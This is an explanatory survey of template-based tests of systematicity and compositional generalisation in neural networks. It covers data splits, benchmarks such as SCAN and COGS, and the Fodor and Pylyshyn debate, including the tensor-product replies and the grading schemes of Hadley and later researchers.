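# Template-based tests of systematicity and compositional generalisation in neural networks

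## How a template-based test works

Template-based tests examine how neural networks generalise in language. An experimenter writes one or more fixed sentence patterns, fills them with words from a small vocabulary, trains a network on some of the resulting sentences and tests it on others. To get the test sentences right, the network must have learned something like a rule, because memorising the training sentences isn't enough. For this purpose, a neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these bit by bit so that the output comes closer to the right answer on each example. Nobody writes grammatical rules into the program, so the tests check whether it has learned to behave as if it had them.

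People who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". This is an example of systematicity, which means that the ability to handle some sentences comes with the ability to handle structurally related ones. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made systematicity a famous problem in 1988 by arguing that the neural networks of the day could not explain it. Compositional generalisation, a closely related term, means correctly handling new combinations of parts learned in training. Researchers have tested networks for both since the 1990s, beginning with vocabularies of about twenty words.

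### Templates, fillers and splits

A template is a fixed sentence pattern with slots, such as Noun Verb Noun. A filler is a word or phrase that goes into a slot. With four nouns (boy, girl, dog, cat) and two verbs (sees, chases), this template gives 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 sentences, from "boy sees boy" to "cat chases cat". A split divides these sentences into a training set, which the network learns from, and a test set, which the experimenter holds back until training ends.

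Experimenters generate sentences instead of collecting them mainly so that they have a complete list of what went into training. A correct answer about "boy chases dog" is stronger evidence of generalisation if "dog" never appeared as an object in training than if it appeared forty times, and either could be true of a collection of news text. Kim and Linzen (2020) generated the sentences in *COGS*, a widely used test built from a small grammar of English, by rule to keep "full control over the distribution of inputs" and to include constructions too rare to count on in natural text. Generating sentences also avoids the need for hand annotation, which is difficult when the right answer is a formula that states a sentence's meaning, because annotators find it hard to agree. According to Donatelli and Koller (2023), in *Compositionality in Computational Linguistics*, early hand-annotated collections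 held fewer than 1,000 sentences. A grammar can produce any number of sentences together with their formulas.

*Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same kind of test to logical formulas. It supplements randomly generated formulas with short templated ones, because in a random formula it is hard to tell how much the pattern under test affects the answer. The templates put each of 12 simple patterns into contexts chosen so that the pattern clearly affects the answer.

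These tests use small vocabularies, but a template can generate a vast number of sentences when the vocabulary is larger. Van der Velde, van der Voort van der Kleij and de Kamps (2004), in *Lack of combinatorial productivity in language processing with simple recurrent networks*, consider the pattern of "John loves dogs and Mary loves cats", which has six slots for nouns, names and verbs. With 1,000 possible words for each slot, the pattern yields 10<sup>18</sup> sentences. No training set could cover even a small fraction of those, so any system that handles them all must be reusing what it learned from a few.

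### Three splits of the same 32 sentences

Everything now depends on which sentences the experimenter holds back. Here are three ways to do it:

- The random split draws 24 sentences by lot for training and leaves 8 for the test.
- The group split trains only on sentences whose words all come from {boy, girl, sees} or all from {dog, cat, chases}. Each group gives 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 sentences, so there are 8 for training and 24 for the test.
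- The dog split removes every sentence in which "dog" is the object. That leaves 24 for training and 8 for the test.

Suppose a learner has to accept or reject each test sentence, and all of them should be accepted. A lookup table accepts a sentence only if that exact sentence was in training. A learner of word pairs accepts it only if both neighbouring pairs ("boy sees" and "sees dog", say) were in training. A learner of the template accepts any sentence that fits Noun Verb Noun, but it can learn the template with either a separate list of words for each slot or a single list of nouns for both noun slots.

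| Learner | Random split | Group split | Dog split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 of 8 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 8 |
| Word pairs | 8 of 8, nearly always | 0 of 24 | 0 of 8 |
| Template, one word list per slot | 8 of 8, nearly always | 24 of 24 | 0 of 8 |
| Template, one shared list of nouns | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

The random split rules out the lookup table but little else. Each word pair occurs in four of the 32 sentences, so it is absent from training only if all four land in the test set. In about 97 of every 100 random splits of this size, every pair appears in training, and the learner of word pairs scores perfectly without a noun category. Larger tests have the same weakness. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tried random splits on SCAN, their set of 20,910 commands such as "jump left twice". Some of these commands join two shorter ones with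 "and" or "after". Even with only 2% of the commands in training, every command without those words that appeared in the test set, alone or as half of a longer command, had also appeared in training, eight times on average.

The learner of word pairs fails on the group split because every test sentence contains a new pair. In 16 of the 24 test sentences, one of the two pairs is new ("boy sees dog"), and in the other 8 both are ("dog sees cat", "boy chases girl"). Van der Velde and colleagues used a larger version, with four groups of two nouns and two verbs each, and tested on sentences where the verb came from a different group than the nouns on either side. They kept pairs like "dog sees" and "sees cat" out of training so that a network couldn't pass the test using word associations alone.

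The group split has 8 training sentences rather than 24, which could by itself make it harder. A random split with 8 training sentences controls for this. On that split the learner of word pairs gets about 8 of 24 right on average, against none on the group split, so the choice of sentences matters even when their number is fixed. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* avoids the problem in some of its splits by replacing each formula that contains the withheld pattern with a logically equivalent one that lacks it, which keeps the training set the same size.

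The dog split distinguishes the two learners. A learner with a separate word list for each slot has "dog" only on its list for the first slot, so it rejects "boy chases dog". A learner with a shared list treats "dog" like the other nouns and accepts the sentence. The training sentences support this generalisation, since "boy", "girl" and "cat" all appear in both slots. They don't prove it, because a language in which "dog" can never be an object would produce the same 24 sentences.

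The material a split withholds from training therefore determines which kind of generalisation the test can detect. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner et al., 2025) classifies existing tests on this basis, on a scale from weak systematicity, which the group split tests, to strong systematicity, which requires a model to handle words in positions where they never appeared in training.

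If every sentence follows the template Noun Verb Noun, the second word is always the verb and the third is always the object. Van der Velde and colleagues worried that a network could learn which category goes with which position, which would remove the difference between training and test sentences. They therefore mixed in sentences with relative clauses, such as "boy who boy hears sees girl", where the third word is a subject.

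The same coincidence between position and role is useful for the dog split. If training included "boy who dog sees chases cat", then "dog" would have appeared in third position without ever being an object, and this would partly help a network that tracks both position and grammar to some extent. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives roughly this reason for using rigid templates to withhold a filler from a role, while using varied sentences to find out which notion of role a network relies on.

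### Compositionality

A learner that accepted every string would also have scored full marks in the table. Real tests avoid this by requiring an answer that can be wrong. Often the answer is a meaning, so the test involves compositionality, which is informally the property that the meanings of the parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. "Boy chases dog" and "dog chases boy" have the same parts but differ in meaning because the parts combine differently.

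The logician Richard Montague gave the idea a precise form in 1970. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, present it as a pairing of rules. For each syntactic rule that builds an expression *F(a, b)* out of *a* and *b*, there is a semantic rule that builds its meaning *G(a′, b′)* out of the meanings *a′* and *b′*. Writing *m* for the function that assigns meanings, the requirement is

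$$m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)).$$

Mathematicians call a function of this kind a homomorphism: combining first and then interpreting gives the same result as interpreting first and then combining.

The 32 sentences need two such pairs of rules. Here, each noun names one individual, and the meaning of "chases" is a record of who chases whom.

1. The syntactic rule *F₁* joins a verb and a noun into a verb phrase, "chases dog". Its partner *G₁* takes the record and the dog and returns the set of those who chase the dog.
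2. The syntactic rule *F₂* joins a noun and a verb phrase into a sentence, "boy chases dog". Its partner *G₂* returns "true" if the boy belongs to that set and "false" if he doesn't.

The meaning of "boy chases dog" is then *G₂(boy′, G₁(chases′, dog′))*, and the meaning of "dog chases boy" is *G₂(dog′, G₁(chases′, boy′))*. Six word meanings and two operations determine all 32 sentence meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) uses the same construction for "Caesar conquered Gaul". The group split and the dog split leave every word and both operations in the training set, so a learner that had extracted them would have all it needs for the test.

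*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) points out that the principle of compositionality has no content without a theory of syntax and a theory of meaning. A lookup table that treats each of the 32 sentences as a single part with no internal structure, and lists its meaning separately, does not formally violate the principle. It is also a principle about languages, and does not specify what would make a speaker or a network compositional. Experimenters who generate data from a grammar usually assume that only a learner with the grammar's rules could pass the test. The learner of word pairs passes the random split without those rules, so the assumption has to be justified for each split.

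### What the networks do

Researchers have used three main task formats. In next-word prediction, the network reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts each next word. After "dog sees", for example, it should predict a noun. This format is easy to set up because the sentences don't have to be assigned meanings, but for the same reason a good score is not direct evidence about how the network interprets sentences.

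In SCAN, the network translates commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" should become LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The commands are built from 13 different words and the outputs from 6 different actions, and each command has exactly one correct translation.

In COGS, the model must translate each sentence into a logical form, a formula that represents the sentence's meaning. For "A cat smiled" the target is `cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)`, which means that there is a cat and it is the agent of a smiling event. The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. Computational linguists call this task semantic parsing.

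Three network designs recur in these experiments:

- The simple recurrent network, which dates from 1990, reads one word at a time and feeds the state of its inner layer back in along with the next word. That gives it a trace of what came before, though the trace fades.
- The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, keeps and discards, and it holds on to information over longer stretches.
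- The Transformer, introduced in 2017, drops word-by-word reading. It processes all the words of its input together, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the others with learned weights. Today's large language models are mostly Transformers.

For SCAN and COGS, experimenters set up the networks as sequence-to-sequence models, which take one string of symbols and produce another. In the recurrent version that Lake and Baroni describe, one network (the encoder) turns the command into a list of numbers, and a second (the decoder) produces the actions one by one from that list. Neither network has a built-in component for nouns, verbs or phrases.

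### Scoring

The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of test items on which the output matches the target symbol for symbol. SCAN targets can be up to 48 actions long, and one wrong action makes the whole output count as wrong.

Next-word prediction can't use exact match, because several words may be correct. Van der Velde and colleagues scored categories instead. At each point they added up the network's activation on words of a permissible category and on words of an impermissible one, and computed

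$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{incorrect activation}}{\text{correct activation} + \text{incorrect activation}}.$$

If three quarters of the activation after "dog sees" falls on nouns and a quarter on verbs, the error is 0.25, regardless of which nouns are activated.

Exact match has a different problem with logical forms, because the same meaning can be written in many ways. Swapping the two halves of the formula for "A cat smiled" doesn't change its meaning, but exact match counts the result as wrong. *ReCOGS* (Wu and colleagues, 2023), a revision of COGS, ignores the order of the conjuncts and allows different variable names, provided the renaming is consistent, so that one variable in the output can't stand for two in the target. According to Wu and colleagues, this amounts to checking that the meanings are equivalent for the COGS language. *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic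 Parsing* (2025) uses an automatic theorem prover to check whether the output and the target are logically equivalent, which also covers formulas with negation and nested quantifiers. According to the same study, most successors of COGS still rely on exact match, so a low score on one of them can reflect both wrong meanings and correct meanings written differently from the target.

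## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

In the 1980s, cognitive scientists disagreed about what kind of machine the mind is. On the classical, or symbolic, view, the mind works much like an ordinary computer. It stores structured, sentence-like expressions and processes them using rules that respond to their structure. Connectionists proposed instead that thinking happens in networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, the forerunners of today's neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the symbolic view, mainly by arguing that people's abilities come in related groups.

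They accepted that the brain could be a network, and that a network could run a symbolic system much as a chip runs a program. Their target was the claim that a network describes thought itself, at the level where mental states stand for things in the world. The argument has five steps:

1. Mental capacities come in structurally related clusters. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
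2. This regularity holds of minds as a matter of law, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Symbolic architectures explain it. The representation of a complex thought contains representations of its parts, and the same parts in another arrangement make up the related thought.
4. Connectionist architectures permit systematic and unsystematic minds alike.
5. So connectionist architectures don't explain it.

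A connectionist could explain systematicity by building a network that runs a symbolic system, but would then be conceding that the mind is symbolic. *Systematicity redux*, a later defence of the argument, presents this as a dilemma: a connectionist theory either fails to explain systematicity or offers no alternative to the symbolic view.

### Systematicity without productivity

An older argument for symbols started from productivity, the capacity to understand indefinitely many sentences by finite means. Since nobody ever understands more than a finite number of sentences, the argument has to assume that the underlying ability is unlimited and that memory and time restrict it. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland rejected this idealisation, pointing to how badly people cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily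 understand "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts clauses inside clauses. But they set productivity aside and looked for a premise that connectionists would accept.

The argument from systematicity does not assume that speakers can produce infinitely many sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn ask the reader to imagine learning English from an enormous but finite phrase book. They object that a student could learn any part of the book without the rest, and so could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Speakers can learn vocabulary this way, knowing "cat" but not "deciduous conifer", but Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that they never learn grammar this way. They call a mind with isolated abilities "punctate" and hold that no such minds exist.

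Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to inference and to animals. A mind that concludes "John went to the store" from a premise about John and Mary should also draw that conclusion from a premise about John, Mary and Susan. An animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They admit that the claim about animals is empirical and say they are "prepared to bet" on it.

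### Whether human thought is systematic

The first step of the argument, that cognition is systematic, is weak because Fodor and Pylyshyn measured nothing. Van Gelder and Niklasson (1994), in *Classicalism and Cognitive Architecture*, complain that the body of the 1988 paper cites no empirical literature for this claim. They looked for evidence on modus tollens, the inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". A 1983 study had asked psychologists, biologists and physicists whether such conclusions follow. When the problem used letters, 41% recognised the inference as valid. In another group, given a version about whether a dog called Rex is a terrier, 69% did. Among those with some training in logic, the gap was wider, at 53% against 91%. The two versions have the same structure, so a mind that responded to structure alone should do equally well on both.

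A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can say that abstract material strains memory and attention but leaves the underlying competence intact. Van Gelder and Niklasson reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn gave up this defence when they declined to rely on idealised abilities. The reply is fair for inference, but it is weaker against the central example, because a person can misjudge an abstract argument and still understand both sentences about John and the girl.

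Phillips and Halford, in *Systematicity*, agree that the 1988 paper treated human systematicity as self-evident, but they report an experiment that supports the claim that people are systematic. Participants saw a nonsense string such as PEJ and one of two shapes, and had to predict a second string. Four strings and two shapes gave eight pairs. Unknown to the participants, the strings behaved like the corners of a square, with one shape standing for a horizontal move and the other for a vertical one. Each new task kept this structure but replaced all the strings and shapes. By the fourth task, 12 participants made an average of 2.00 errors in their first pass through the eight pairs. Someone who had noticed only surface regularities, such as that no string predicts itself, would have made 3.34. The structural strategy should produce about two errors, because two observed pairs can be enough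 to work out the others. The experiment therefore shows that people can generalise by structure when the material carries no meaning, but it doesn't show that they must, which is what the second step claims.

Van Gelder and Niklasson also object that nobody had defined systematicity. "Structurally related" abilities could be any of several sets, and symbolic architectures predict only some of these sets. They argue that until someone specifies which set is meant, there is no fact about whether symbols explain systematicity.

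Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, gives a definition for the central example, adapted from the philosopher Brian McLaughlin. An agent is systematic if its architecture causally ensures that it can think or understand *aRb* ("*a* stands in relation *R* to *b*") if and only if it can think or understand *bRa*. Hadley leaves out belief, because someone who can believe that Kim sees a tree may be unable to believe that a tree sees Kim. The definition answers the charge of vagueness for this family of thoughts, but not for inference. Because it requires the architecture to cause the link between the two abilities, an agent that has both by coincidence doesn't count as systematic.

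### What a list leaves unexplained

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the third and fourth steps with a language of four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A lookup table with four entries handles this language perfectly, and is probably the most efficient way to store it. Now suppose that every mind that speaks the language has all four sentences, never just two or three. The table doesn't explain this, because a table with *aRb* but not *bRa* would be equally good.

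The four sentences *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb* can form 15 different non-empty lists, and 8 of these contain one of *aRb* and *bRa* without the other. A grammar with a single list of terms and the rule "any term, then *R*, then any term" allows only three non-empty languages: *aRa* alone, *bRb* alone, or all four sentences. None of these contains *aRb* without *bRa*, or *bRa* without *aRb*.

This result depends on the grammar having one shared list. With a separate list for each slot, the number of possible languages rises to nine, and six of them contain one of *aRb* and *bRa* without the other. Such a grammar is as symbolic as the first. Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *A category theory explanation for systematicity*, make the same objection with a grammar that they call G2:

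- Proposition → John loves *Patient*, or *Agent* loves Mary
- *Agent* → John, or Mary
- *Patient* → John, or Mary

G2 produces "John loves John", "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves Mary", but never "Mary loves John". Its representations have parts, and both names occur in both roles, so having parts doesn't guarantee systematicity. The symbolic theorist needs a further assumption to rule out grammars like G2. Phillips and Wilson follow the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa in comparing this assumption to the epicycles of Earth-centred astronomy, which made the theory fit the planets' observed motions without explaining them.

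Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that a symbol system can be made unsystematic, but observe that this takes extra clauses. On their view, symbolic systems are systematic "by default", and a gap in systematicity needs a special reason. This seems right about the examples, since G2 is visibly the clumsier grammar. But it is a weaker claim than Fodor and Pylyshyn's original one that "punctate minds can't happen", because a default can have exceptions.

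Some evidence bears on which symbolic grammar people have. In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist Steven Pinker for the finding that children never give noun phrases one internal structure as subjects and another as objects. Hadley counters that, according to other studies, very young children lack the stronger forms of systematicity. Either way, such evidence can't show that symbols as such rule out other grammars.

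### The category-theoretic repair

Phillips and Wilson try to derive systematicity without the extra assumption. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that characterises structures by the maps between them. A product of two sets *A* and *B* is a set *P* with one map to *A* and one to *B*. For any other set with maps to *A* and *B*, there must be exactly one map to *P* that reproduces those maps when followed by *P*'s own. If *A* is the set of possible agents and *B* the set of possible patients (those the action is done to), and both contain John and Mary, the four ordered pairs form a product. The three sentences of G2 don't form one because the pair (Mary, John) is missing.

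The labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 also form a product if a table states the agent and patient for each label, so requiring a product does not rule out the lookup table. Phillips and Wilson exclude it by requiring a general construction (a functor) that builds the pairs out of their members. This requirement does not determine whether the agent or the patient comes first, since either order works equally well. A mind that used one order for "John loves Mary" and the other for "Mary loves John" would take John to be the lover in both.

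To fix the order they use an adjunction, a certain kind of match between two constructions. Here one construction duplicates an object and the other forms products. Let *ag* be the map from a proposition to its agent, and *pt* the map to its patient. The adjunction guarantees that exactly one map of the required kind satisfies

$$\langle ag, pt\rangle = (ag \times pt)\circ\langle 1, 1\rangle.$$

Reading the equation from the right, we copy the proposition, then take the agent of the first copy and the patient of the second. "John loves Mary" becomes (John, Mary). The swapped map, *pt* × *ag*, would give (Mary, John) and violate the equation. A system that represents "John loves Mary" as (John, Mary) must also represent "Mary loves John" as (Mary, John), because it has only one map to use.

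The derivation is valid, but it starts from maps that cover every proposition in the family, including "Mary loves John". A critic can ask why a mind should have the whole family to begin with. In *Categorial Compositionality*, a longer version of the argument, Phillips and Wilson (2010) concede that assigning elements to sets is an assumption, but deny that it is ad hoc. In *Systematicity and a Categorical Theory of Cognitive Architecture* (2016), they still found no consensus among cognitive scientists on how to explain systematicity.

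### Tensor products

The fourth step is about networks, and Fodor and Pylyshyn supported it with the networks they knew. In some, a single node stood for a whole thought, so a network could have a node for *aRb* without having one for *bRa*. Other proposals used features such as "John-agent" and "girl-patient". If these features have no internal structure, "John-agent" has no more in common with "John-patient" than with "has-a-handle", and a network might have "John-agent" but lack "John-patient".

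In *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987), Smolensky had already described a way to give such features structure, which he developed further in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). Each filler and each role is a vector, a list of numbers that a group of units can represent by their activity. The network binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and it represents a whole structure by adding up the bindings.

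Two dimensions are enough for an example. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role (0, 1). Adding John and Mary without any roles gives (1, 1) for both sentences, which loses the information about who loves whom. With roles, "John loves Mary" is

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{John as agent}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Mary as patient}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},
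$$

and "Mary loves John" is

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Mary as agent}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{John as patient}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example omits it. To recover the agent, the network multiplies the matrix by the agent vector. The first matrix gives (1, 0), the vector for John, and the second gives (0, 1), the vector for Mary. "John as agent" and "John as patient" now have something in common, because both are built from the same vector for John.

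In this example John's vector is visible as a column of the matrix. Usually it isn't. Keep the two names as they are, but let the agent role be (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role (0.8, −0.6). "John loves Mary" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

No row or column of this matrix is the vector for John or for Mary, but multiplying the matrix by the agent vector still gives exactly (1, 0), which is John's vector. The network can therefore recover John from the representation, even though his vector is no longer a literal part of it.

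### Fodor and McLaughlin's reply

Fodor and McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990 with two arguments, which Hadley quotes and disputes. One is that a symbol can affect what a mind does only if it is actually present. In a symbolic system, writing down *aRb* includes writing down *a*, *R* and *b*. In a tensor product, they argue, the parts are imaginary and so can't have effects.

Hadley answers that the parts do have effects, through the whole. The vector for John helps determine the numbers in the matrix, and those numbers determine what the network does next. He cites a network built by the philosopher David Chalmers, which turned representations of active sentences into representations of passive ones without first taking them apart, even when the sentences were new to it. Hadley's argument seems stronger, because in the rotated example a different vector for John would produce a different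 matrix and, with the same connections downstream, could produce different behaviour.

Fodor and McLaughlin's other argument is harder to answer. They allow that Smolensky could wire a network to represent *aRb* if and only if it represents *bRa*. But he could just as easily wire one to represent *aRb* if and only if it represents *zSq*, or *The Last of the Mohicans*. The architecture allows all of these equally, whereas it is a law of nature that representing *aRb* and representing *bRa* go together. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made a similar point in 1988, when they argued that a theory has to supply the mechanism that makes all the networks in nature systematic, not just stipulate that they are.

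Hadley quotes Smolensky's 1994 reply that the symbolic theory "gets systematicity by assuming it". He finds this too harsh, since symbolic theorists have at least the outline of a mechanism, but he argues that this outline doesn't guarantee systematicity. Having *a*, *R* and *b* as parts of *aRb* doesn't by itself enable anyone to think *bRa*. The mind also needs a procedure that recombines the parts, and nothing in Fodor and McLaughlin's account rules out evolution having produced a different procedure. If symbolic theorists may assume the right procedure, connectionists may assume the right connection weights, and systematicity then follows with equal necessity in both cases.

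G2 is a symbolic system with the wrong procedure, so it supports Hadley. This leaves only a difference of degree in Fodor and McLaughlin's argument, in that the simplest symbolic grammars are systematic, while a network needs a special design. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Smolensky himself accepted that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols but takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network.

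Neither side conceded. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that no major supporter of the symbolic view had accepted in print that a connectionist model met the challenge. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) still argued that Smolensky's solution failed. As Fodor describes it, Smolensky was by then proposing that the vectors encode the tree structures of symbolic theories. This makes the solution more powerful, but also brings it closer to the concession in the dilemma, that the network runs a symbolic system.

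### Behaving systematically and having to

Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that the dispute was about why a mind must have related abilities together, not whether a network can behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn had to think that a network could, since they held that human minds are systematic and that networks might implement them.

Tests with templates and splits measure behaviour. They became relevant to the dispute after Hadley, in other work from the 1990s, recast systematicity as a question about what a learner can do with new sentences. In 2023, Lake and Baroni claimed on the basis of such tests to have met the challenge. But a perfect score shows that one trained network is systematic, and the fourth step of the argument already allows for such networks. To address the word "must" in the argument, an experiment has to examine the range of networks that an architecture and a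 training procedure produce.

Phillips and Halford trained a network on one version of the string-and-shape task, reset a single connection weight, retrained the network on seven of the eight pairs of a second version, and tested it on the eighth. It got the eighth pair right in seven of ten runs. When they reset three weights, the network learned all seven training pairs in four of the runs, and got the eighth pair wrong in all four. These results show that the architecture can generalise by structure, but that nothing in it guarantees that it will, even after it has learned every training pair.

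## Familiar words in new combinations and new positions

A network can go beyond its training sentences by a little or by a lot. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, proposed grading networks by how far they can go, and distinguished three levels:

- A network with weak systematicity handles new sentences after training on a corpus in which every word appears in every syntactic position open to it. The new sentences contain no new words and have the same structures as the training sentences.
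- A network with quasi-systematicity also handles new sentences with a clause embedded in them, provided that each word in the clause has held the same position in some simple training sentence.
- A network with strong systematicity handles words in positions where they never appeared in training, whether in a simple sentence or in an embedded clause.

| Level | Training sentences | Test sentence | What is new |
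|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Ann saw Bob. Bob heard Ann. | Ann heard Bob. | The combination |
| Quasi | Ann saw Tom. Tom heard Sue. Bob knows that Ann heard Sue. | Bob knows that Ann heard Tom. | "Tom" in an embedded clause |
| Strong | Ann saw Bob. Sue saw Ann. Ann heard Sue. | Bob heard Ann. | "Bob" as a subject |

Hadley made the top level harder in a 1993 version, which also requires a strongly systematic network to process new embedded sentences with words in new positions, such as "Sue knows that Bob heard Ann". Later researchers mostly use this version. They also relax weak systematicity, so that a word only has to have appeared during training in the positions it occupies in the test.

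Hadley argued that people reach the strong level early. A child at the zoo who hears "look at the otter" and asks what an otter is may soon say "this otter is chasing the other one", using the new word as a subject for the first time. Networks of the time had not shown anything comparable. In 1990, Mark St. John and James McClelland trained a network to work out who did what in sentences built from ten nouns and ten verbs. They held out 250 of the 2,000 sentences for testing, and the network got 97% of those right. But each noun fills each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences, and a random split would almost never put all 200 in the test set. If the split was random, the network had almost certainly seen each noun in each position during training, so it had shown only weak systematicity.

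Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, proposed a rival scale with six levels. At level 0 the test contains nothing new. Level 1 adds new formulas made of familiar parts in familiar positions, level 2 familiar parts in new positions, level 3 entirely new parts, level 4 new depths of embedding, and level 5 new parts at new depths. They trained a network on 126 inferences without the symbol *s* to turn formulas such as *p → q* into equivalents such as *¬p ∨ q*. In each of five runs, the network then got all 162 inferences with *s* right, which puts it at level 3.

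However, *s* was not entirely new to the network, because a separate network had already given it a code that marked it as a proposition, like *p* and *q*. Niklasson and van Gelder defend this by saying that nobody could use the word "zork" properly without knowing whether it is a noun or a verb. That seems reasonable, but the network was still given the new symbol's category and didn't have to infer it.

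### A failure at the weak level

Even weak systematicity would be very useful to a language learner. Van der Velde and colleagues calculated what a weakly systematic learner would need to master their 10<sup>18</sup> sentences like "John loves dogs and Mary loves cats". They divided the vocabulary into 100 groups of ten nouns and ten verbs, so that each group yields a million sentences. A learner that trains on a tenth of each group's sentences needs 10<sup>7</sup> in total, and would get the rest by recombining words across groups.

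Their group split, with its four groups of two nouns and two verbs, tested whether simple recurrent networks can do this. One group was "boy", "girl", "sees" and "hears", and another was "dog", "cat", "chases" and "kicks". There were three templates:

- Simple: Noun Verb Noun, as in "boy sees girl".
- Right-branching: Noun Verb Noun who Verb Noun, as in "boy sees girl who hears girl".
- Centre-embedded: Noun who Noun Verb Verb Noun, as in "boy who boy hears sees girl".

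These templates allow 32 simple and 256 complex training sentences within the four groups. Ten networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, learned to predict the next word. Training began with only simple sentences and ended with four complex sentences for every simple one. Van der Velde and colleagues then combined words from different groups in the test sentences and measured the share of activation on words whose category could not grammatically come next.

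| Words in the sentence come from | Mean error |
|---|---|
| One group (training sentences) | 0.061 |
| Two groups | 0.250 |
| Three groups | 0.273 |
| Four groups | 0.309 |

The error rose and fell through a mixed sentence, depending on how well the current word alone predicts the next category. It would have risen steadily if the networks had gradually lost information about the structure. After a full stop, for example, the error was low in every condition, because every training sentence starts with a noun. To check this explanation, van der Velde and colleagues gave the networks seven words in random order, followed by a test word. The errors followed a similar pattern, although at a few points the networks did somewhat better on mixed sentences than on this "word salad".

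Van der Velde and colleagues then added training sentences that connected the four groups, such as "boy follows cat" and "dog loves girl", since without them the networks arguably had no reason to treat the groups as parts of one language. The new networks learned "boy sees girl", "dog hears cat" and even "girl who dog hears obeys clerk", but still failed on "boy hears girl". Van der Velde and colleagues argue that no human speaker shows this combination of abilities, and that a better learning algorithm wouldn't help, since the networks had already learned the training sentences almost perfectly. The second claim is weak, because two networks can fit the same training sentences equally well and still differ on new ones, and the work that followed depended on this difference.

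### A baseline for failure

Frank (2006), in *Learn more by training less*, objected that van der Velde and colleagues had never defined failure. Their networks did worse on mixed sentences than on training sentences, but they might still have done better than a network that doesn't generalise at all. Frank's score compares the two. Let *a* be the share of the network's activation that falls on words that can grammatically come next. Let *p* be the share that would fall on them if the network knew the training sentences perfectly but used only the current word to predict the next. Then

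$$
\text{score}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a-p}{1-p} & \text{if } a>p,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a-p}{p} & \text{if } a\le p.\end{cases}
$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, a completely wrong one scores −1, and a network that relies on the current word alone scores 0.

Suppose the network has read "boy chases", a mixed beginning after which only a noun can follow. To find *p*, we count what follows verbs in training. At a ratio of four to one, ten typical training sentences include two simple, four right-branching and four centre-embedded ones, with 2 + 8 + 8 = 18 verbs in total. The first verb in each centre-embedded sentence comes just before another verb. The other 14 verbs come before a noun, so *p* = 14/18, or about 0.78. A network with 90% of its activation on nouns scores (0.90 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or about 0.55. A network with 70% on nouns scores −0.10, although its error on the older measure is only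 0.30.

The older measure can also understate a network's performance. After "boy who dog follows", only a verb can come next, and *p* is 4/18, or about 0.22. A network with 40% of its activation on verbs has an error of 0.60 there, but its score is 0.23, so it does better than it could using the current word alone.

Frank repeated the experiment with the same vocabulary and the same number of recurrent units (20), using the hardest test sentences, whose words come from as many groups as possible. The average score was above zero at every word, and in 61.7% of the complex test sentences the score was positive at every word. Frank concluded that these networks have some weak systematicity, though it is far from perfect. However, a positive score is fairly weak evidence of systematicity. Van der Velde and colleagues had already suggested that their networks also learned associations between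 words two places apart, and such associations could raise a score above zero even if the network had not learned the template.

The experiment becomes more informative when Frank varies the network and the language:

- Performance on new sentences improved as the recurrent layer grew from 10 to 40 units, and then fell as it grew to 100.
- A larger vocabulary helped a little, an effect that later work found in other networks too. With 40 recurrent units and 42 words instead of 18, the share of complex test sentences with positive scores throughout reached 84.2%.
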